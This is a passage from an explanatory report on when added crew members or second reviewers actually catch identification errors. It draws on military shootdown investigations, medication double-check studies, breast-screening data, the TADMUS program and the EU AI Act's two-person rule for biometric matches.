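More recent cases can't yet add much, because these two reports don't describe who in a crew noticed a conflict or objected. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and that an American aircraft shot down an F-16 on December 4. *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (CBS News, 2026) says the finding about the F-16 comes from a preliminary investigation.

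### The errors that crews caught

A crew that corrects a wrong label in time doesn't shoot anything down, so there is usually no public investigation. This makes accident records a biased sample of crews' mistakes.

The bias can be very large. Suppose crews wrongly identify 1,000 harmless aircraft as hostile. In 900 cases a colleague objects, and the captain accepts 98% of those objections. That leaves 18 cases in which the captain ignored an objection and 100 in which nobody objected. If all 118 end in a shootdown, investigators will find that the crew was silent in 85% of them, although crews objected to 90% of the mistakes. (These figures are invented and far higher than the real number of shootdowns.)

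The three cases include a few errors that people stopped, or may have stopped. The *Gettysburg* also tracked a third friendly jet but didn't fire at it. Perhaps somebody recognized the jet, or perhaps the crew had already realized what was happening, but the public accounts don't include the reason. The command element also ordered F-15 pilots to break off their pursuit of an Iraqi aircraft, though the concern was a possible trap and not a wrong identity. These examples are too few and incomplete to show how often people caught errors.

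Seifert and Hutchins's study of Navy navigation teams comes closest to an unselected record, because they watched ordinary work whether or not it went wrong. Accident reports about the same teams would have made them look much worse at catching errors. But the study doesn't show how often an air-defense crew catches a wrong label.

Selection also affects any comparison between small and large crews. In the earlier shared-fault example, 5% of the errors were invisible to every watcher, and each watcher independently missed 20% of the rest. The table shows what an investigator would find among the errors that everyone missed.

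| Watchers | Errors that get past everyone | Share of those that no watcher could have seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 21% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 57% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 87% |

Adding two watchers prevents about three-quarters of the accidents. But an investigator who looks only at accidents involving three watchers will conclude that watchers nearly always fail together. A record full of shared failures is therefore not enough to conclude that extra watchers add little.

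In the three real cases, unlike in the example, investigators found that somebody had access to information that contradicted the mistake. These errors may have gone uncaught, even though somebody could have noticed them, because crews often fail to consult other sources. But these are three famous cases out of an unknown number, and shootdowns that look unavoidable may attract less attention than those in which investigators can point to a missed clue.

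Hindsight also makes errors look easier to catch. Investigators know what the aircraft was and have weeks to collect clues that may have been on different consoles, known to different people or on different ships. When they say the crew had enough information, they don't necessarily mean that any one person had it in time. The chairman's review of the *Vincennes* case tried to allow for this by stressing how little time the captain had. The *Gettysburg* investigators judged that there had been enough time.

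Official investigations also contain errors. In the Black Hawk case, GAO found that the accident board had quoted inaccurate testimony that the Airborne Command Element had no authority over such encounters. The board's president also wrongly blamed the helicopters' IFF code for the lack of an electronic reply. The board had a 42-day limit and was partly meant to preserve evidence for disciplinary action and lawsuits. People who expect such consequences may be reluctant to admit that they noticed a problem and kept quiet.

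Some of the evidence is useful even if the accidents aren't typical. The adviser on the *Vincennes* testified to trusting the report of a descent because of who had made it. This is direct evidence that the adviser relied on someone else's report when both could have checked the altitude, so we don't have to infer it from their both being wrong. But testimony can be unreliable. The crew's memories of what they had seen, and when they had reported it, differed so much from the recorded data that investigators called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist.

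## When an added crew member does work as a check

According to the third view, an extra operator's value depends on how the crew is arranged. The strongest version of this view is that an added person is a check if they have evidence the others lack, a personal duty to look at it, and the standing to object.

The three shootdowns fit this view fairly well. The captain's adviser on the *Vincennes* didn't look at the altitude, each radar controller over Iraq could leave the helicopters to the other, and the lawyer in the *Gettysburg*'s strike group couldn't order a ship to stop firing.

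Someone who meets only two of the conditions may add very little, because the conditions multiply. Suppose a watcher's evidence exposes 90% of wrong labels, the watcher looks at it 90% of the time, and the captain accepts 90% of the resulting objections. The watcher then stops 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of wrong labels. If looking is nobody's particular job and happens only 20% of the time, the figure falls to 16%, and even perfect evidence would raise it only to 18%. (These figures are invented.)

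Nobody seems to have tested all three conditions together in an air-defense crew. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, breast screening and laboratory tasks, where second checks are routine and researchers can count errors.

### Checking after someone else

A second checker often already knows the first one's result. Cymek and Manzey studied this in 2022 with pairs who inspected the quality of chemical products one after the other. According to Cymek and colleagues, some of the second inspectors could see that the first made almost no errors. These inspectors checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who inspected alone.

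A blind check, made without knowing the first checker's result, removes that running score. The second checker can't copy an answer or work out that almost nothing is left to find. But a blind check doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to look, and partners in the 2016 Berlin experiment checked less than lone operators even though neither learned what the other had caught. Each checker therefore probably also needs a personal duty to check, backed by individual feedback like that in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*.

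The most direct comparison of independent and collaborative checking is *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), in which 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. People were also more accurate when they only had to match two pieces of information than when they had to analyze several. This suggests that a second check of an aircraft's altitude will be more reliable than a second check of its intent.

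Even the better kind of double-check may be no better than one careful person. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare, and two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. Two of the studies concerned aviation and three concerned chemical manufacturing, so the review probably overlaps with the flight-simulator and Berlin experiments rather than adding nine separate pieces of evidence.

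### Two nurses and one dose

For decades, children's hospitals have required two nurses to check certain drugs. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses.

| What the second nurse did | Doses | Share |
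|---|---|---|
| Checked independently | 36 | 1.0% |
| Checked after the first nurse had shared information (a "primed" check) | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Made an incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses nearly always obeyed the rule and almost never made an independent check. Where policy required double-checking, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check than without one, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. (The person who identified the errors didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose, so the researchers were relying on a blind check themselves.)

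This is evidence against primed checks, but 36 independent checks are far too few to judge whether independent checking works. Even for primed checks the comparison is imprecise, because only 231 doses had no complete check.

The optional checks had a better result. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the other 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those. Perhaps nurses who ask for a second opinion have a particular doubt and get it resolved. But they may also be more careful to begin with, and an observational study can't fully separate the two explanations.

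Interviews and fieldwork help explain why independent checks were so rare. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes the second check as "performative at best". Two nurses had to sign for each dose, so a quick primed check satisfied the rule. One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for a familiar dose, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Skipping the repeat saves time, but it could miss an error made on Wednesday.

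Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found more ordinary obstacles to double-checking, including interruptions, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a free colleague. They also warn that a record of a second check doesn't show that anyone checked independently. A ship's log with two names beside an identification would have the same weakness.

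Almost every check on a warship is primed, because the crew hear each other's reports over their headsets. A watcher who hears "F-14, descending" before looking at the screen already knows what they are supposed to find. The Joint Chiefs chairman's proposal to have an air-warfare coordinator confirm important reports would work better if the coordinator read the altitude before hearing the operator's report. A captain could help by asking how the altitude is changing instead of asking someone to confirm a descent.

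The second checker should also find the aircraft independently, by selecting its symbol on the screen instead of entering a track number a colleague reads out. That number can belong to another aircraft, as may have happened aboard the *Vincennes*.

### A second reader who can't see the first one's answer

Breast screening provides far more data than any crew experiment. In England, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Some centers set their software to hide the first reader's opinion, so the second reader sees only the word "Entered". *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blind and non-blind second readings for 1,119,191 women at 43 centers.

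Second readers seemed to be influenced by a first reader's decision to recall a woman, but not by a decision not to recall her. Among women at their first screening whom the first reader had recalled, the second reader also recalled about 75% when they could see the first reader's decision and 70% when they couldn't. Among those the first reader had not recalled, the second reader recalled about 2.3% either way. If air-defense crews behave similarly, hiding a colleague's opinion may do more to prevent a false "hostile" report from spreading than to help anyone notice a threat that others have missed.

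At these centers, a third reader or a group settled disagreements. When the second reader copied the first reader's decision to recall a woman, the case could skip that review. The table shows the final results per 1,000 women.

| | Second reader blind | Second reader not blind |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 39.6 | 41.6 |
| Cancers found | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| False alarms | 30.8 | 33.0 |

Blind reading went with about two fewer false alarms per 1,000 women, while the difference in cancers could easily be chance. Some of the reduction in recalls probably came from differences between the centers. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind, 50.9 per 1,000 instead of 53.5, and a first reader has no earlier decision to copy. (First readers may also behave differently if they expect a colleague to see their answer.)

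The results were different in a Dutch program that recalled a woman whenever either reader wanted to. Cooper and colleagues report that blind pairs there found 83.1% of cancers, compared with 75.5% for non-blind pairs, so they missed nearly a third fewer. They also raised more false alarms, 26 per 1,000 women instead of 22. A blind second reader therefore catches more when one objection is enough, but the main benefit may be fewer false alarms when somebody arbitrates. A captain who wants blind checks has to decide in advance what happens when the two answers differ.

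Experience also affects the second reader's independence. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) covers 83,265 examinations at a Scottish service where the second reader starts blind but can look at the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more with colleagues who were more experienced than themselves than with those who were less experienced. The gap in experience accounted for about 16% of the variation in agreement between pairs.

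The records didn't show who had looked, and agreement had no clear relationship with the number of cancers found. The pattern would still be worrying on a ship, where a junior operator can usually hear what a senior one thinks. Asking the junior operator to report first would give the captain at least one answer given without deference.

Even a second reader who can't see the first reader's result adds fewer detections, because the first reader has already found the easy cases. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 screenings. First readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. Second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. The second readers added about 6.5 false alarms for every additional cancer, compared with 3.8 for every cancer the first readers found. Most people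 would probably accept those extra false alarms to find another cancer, since a false alarm leads to more tests, but wrongly holding fire could result in the loss of a ship.

### Evidence that isn't on the display

In the English program, two readers and an arbiter still missed about 17% of the cancers found within three years. Some of the missed cancers probably hadn't formed yet or didn't show on the X-ray, so no arrangement of readers could have found them. Similarly, no arrangement of operators can catch an error in the shared picture that they have no way to check.

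Suppose an airliner with a dead transponder and an attacking aircraft produce exactly the same symbols and numbers on the display, and both are labeled "hostile". If a watcher who sees that display objects to the label 10% of the time, the rate will be the same for both aircraft, because nothing on the screen distinguishes them. Training the watcher, hiding colleagues' opinions or adding ten more watchers can change the rate of objections, but only by the same amount for both aircraft. The crew can't get better at telling them apart until somebody obtains information that differs between the two.

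That information could come from another sensor, radio contact with the aircraft, or a pilot who flies close enough to look. An operator who can get it can check for the error.

Raw sensor data can also help, but only with some errors. If the software has merged two aircraft into one track, an operator watching the separate radar measurements might notice both. But if every radar correctly shows one aircraft in one place, the raw measurements may contain no clue that it is an airliner.

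A person with a separate source can be worth more than a better watcher without one. In the earlier example, the display hid 5% of errors from everyone, and each watcher missed 20% of the rest. Two watchers together missed 8.8%, and a third reduced this to 5.8%. Now suppose the third person watches a separate sensor and catches only 48% of errors, but does so equally often whether or not the display reveals them. The share that gets past all three is

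0.088 × (1 − 0.48) = 4.6%

The person with the separate sensor could catch as few as 35% of errors and still be as useful as the third display watcher, who would catch 76% when working alone.

This depends on the source being separate, and a second ship with the same IFF fault as the *Gettysburg* would not have been. It also depends on what the operator expects to see, which may have influenced the F-15 pilots over Iraq. Ideally, a pilot sent to identify a contact should describe its shape and markings before hearing what the ship's crew thinks it is, provided the pilot knows enough about the danger to approach safely.

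A crew member who watches a separate source should also be able to explain what it means when that source detects nothing, as happened with the *Vincennes*'s electronic warfare receiver. They should know what further evidence would resolve the uncertainty.

Whaley and Kelly mention an easier way to get a fresh view. An interruption, a shift change or even a restroom break can be enough to make someone reconsider. Someone who returns to the room without having heard the crew's conclusion could be a useful second reader of the display, though they still couldn't see anything that isn't on it.

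### What the Navy tried after the *Vincennes*

The loss of the airliner led to Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a large research program on how air-defense crews make decisions. On The Human Behavior Podcast, Joan Johnston, a psychologist who worked on the program, recalls a directive to fund six years of research on training and the design of combat systems.

In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) describe early tests in which experienced officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033 and remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. Some kept their first assessment of a threat for the whole scenario despite new information.

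The researchers built an additional display for the commanding officer and the tactical action officer. It plots an aircraft's height over time, with an arrow showing whether the aircraft is climbing or descending. Another panel lists the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track, along with the assumptions the assessment depends on. For example, to treat an aircraft as a threat, an officer may have to assume that it carries a weapon.

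An arrow could make a reading error much easier to notice, and the list of contrary evidence could expose a picture error that can be checked against data the ship already has. The display adds no new data, so it can't reveal other picture errors. But an officer who sees how much of the case is assumption may send an aircraft to look, which Morrison and colleagues suggest as one way to resolve the doubt.

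Eight expert teams tested an earlier version. Each completed two simulated scenarios with the display and two without it, so the researchers could compare every team with itself. They recorded the teams' actions and conversations, and experts noted once a minute whether the two officers were using the display, which they were in 66% of the observations. With the display, teams identified significantly more critical contacts early, took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats, and exchanged significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation.

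These results are encouraging, but none measures how often one person caught another's error. Fewer clarifying messages could mean that the officers understood the situation better, or that they asked colleagues fewer useful questions. More defensive actions against real threats don't necessarily mean fewer shots at airliners. The experiment also couldn't show which part of the display helped.

The next step was to combine the display with training. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (1999), Johnston, Paris and Smith reported that earlier TADMUS experiments had shown benefits from each separately. They set out a comparison between eight six-person crews on an ordinary training simulator and eight that also had the new display and about five and a half hours of extra training.

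After a practice scenario, the trained crews would replay it to see what had actually been there, then work out for themselves what had gone wrong. They would also see what the captain and tactical action officer had on their screens. That could strengthen an operator's standing to object, because an operator who knows what the captain can't see has a better idea of when to speak. This training is more ambitious than the short lesson on bias that helped Skitka's students.

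The main measures were whether crews took the right actions in time and ratings of their teamwork, including how well they supported each other. Raters had found it hard to agree on the first measure. With eight crews in each group, an effect would also have to be very large, about one and a half standard deviations, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A useful but modest improvement in catching errors could easily go unnoticed.

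In these simulated crews, four operators viewed the shared picture at their own displays, and the captain and tactical action officer viewed it on a large screen. Only the electronic warfare supervisor also had a display from a separate sensor. The training could teach the other five to use that supervisor's evidence, but it couldn't give them new sources of their own.

### A law that requires two people

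Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches a face on a security camera to a database. An organization may not act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The rule doesn't apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. It also doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, and the whole Act excludes purely military uses. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirement from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

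The law requires the checkers to have authority as well as competence, which addresses their standing to object, and it gives two particular people a duty to look. But the article doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first one's answer, or the two to use separate evidence. Both may compare the same two photographs, knowing that the software has proposed a match. If the photographs show two people who look alike, both checkers may make the same mistake.

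The Act's introductory text says that automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be enough. The hospital study suggests that such records could look excellent even if hardly any of the checks were independent. An organization could do better by hiding the first checker's answer until the second has entered theirs, and by giving one of them evidence other than the photograph, such as where the person in it was that day.

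### Measuring a crew with planted errors

A commander can test whether two operators are independent by putting wrong labels into a simulated air picture and counting the ones both miss. Suppose each operator works without hearing the other and misses 40 of 200 wrong labels, but 30 of those are the same labels.

| | Second operator catches it | Second operator misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **First operator catches it** | 150 | 10 |
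| **First operator misses it** | 10 | 30 |

Each operator misses 20% of the labels, so if they were independent, the second would miss 20% of the first one's 40 misses, which is eight. The actual number is 30. The formula that Yang and Park applied to one person's successive actions gives the degree of dependence:

(30 − 40 × 0.2) / (40 × 0.8) = 22/32 = 69%

The second operator catches ten labels that the first missed, when an independent one would have caught 32. The pair misses 15% of the labels, compared with 20% for one operator. An independent pair would miss 4%, which is what someone looking only at the individual scores would have expected.

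Even with 200 planted errors, the estimate is fairly rough, with a plausible range of about 50% to 85%, because it is based only on the 40 errors that the first operator missed. With 20 planted errors and the same rates, the first operator would miss only four, and a single different answer would change the result substantially.

The total also doesn't show why the two operators miss the same labels, so the test should include several kinds of error and count each separately. Suppose the display gave no clue to 25 of the 200 labels, and both operators missed all of those. Each then missed 15 of the other 175, including five that both missed. The dependence between the operators on these 175 is about 27%, so most of the original 69% came from the display.

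The commander can use this to choose a remedy. Making the operators fully independent on the 175 visible errors would reduce the number of errors both miss from 30 to about 26. Giving one operator a separate sensor that exposes 12 of the 25 hidden errors would reduce it to 18, if that operator notices all 12 and still watches the display as carefully as before.

Hospitals already use planted errors in training. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which participants found or avoided a median of six of eight problems. The rate varied by type. For example, 63% noticed an expired drug and 55% a documented allergy. They completed a median of only one of the seven steps in a proper double-check. A ship could learn something similar by recording what operators look at as well as which errors they catch.

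The test must also include many correct labels, because false objections can do more harm than the extra catches do good. In real operations, perhaps one label in 1,000 is wrong. Suppose the two operators keep the same miss rates and each independently objects to 2% of correct labels. Out of 100,000 labels, the second operator catches five wrong ones that the first missed and objects to about 1,960 correct ones that the first accepted, or roughly 390 false objections per extra catch. If the operators' misses were independent, the figure would be about 120.

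Most crews couldn't work like that, but they could reserve the second check for tracks the captain may be about to fire on. Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals concentrate double-checks on higher-risk situations.

Time also limits independent checking. Westbrook and colleagues found that it took an average of 6.4 minutes to double-check a dose. On the *Vincennes*, about seven minutes passed between the airliner's appearance on the display and the captain's decision to fire. A crew could read an altitude twice in a few seconds, but to find separate evidence in time, it would have to start looking almost as soon as the track appeared. A Patriot crew with 15 seconds would need to have that evidence already.

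The checks also take attention from other work. Johnston recalls being able to stand listening to the voice circuits on real ships for only five or ten minutes, and every extra report adds to the noise on them. A planted-error test should therefore give the operators their normal duties and count what they neglect while checking. A crew that catches ten more wrong labels but notices an incoming missile 20 seconds later may be worse off.
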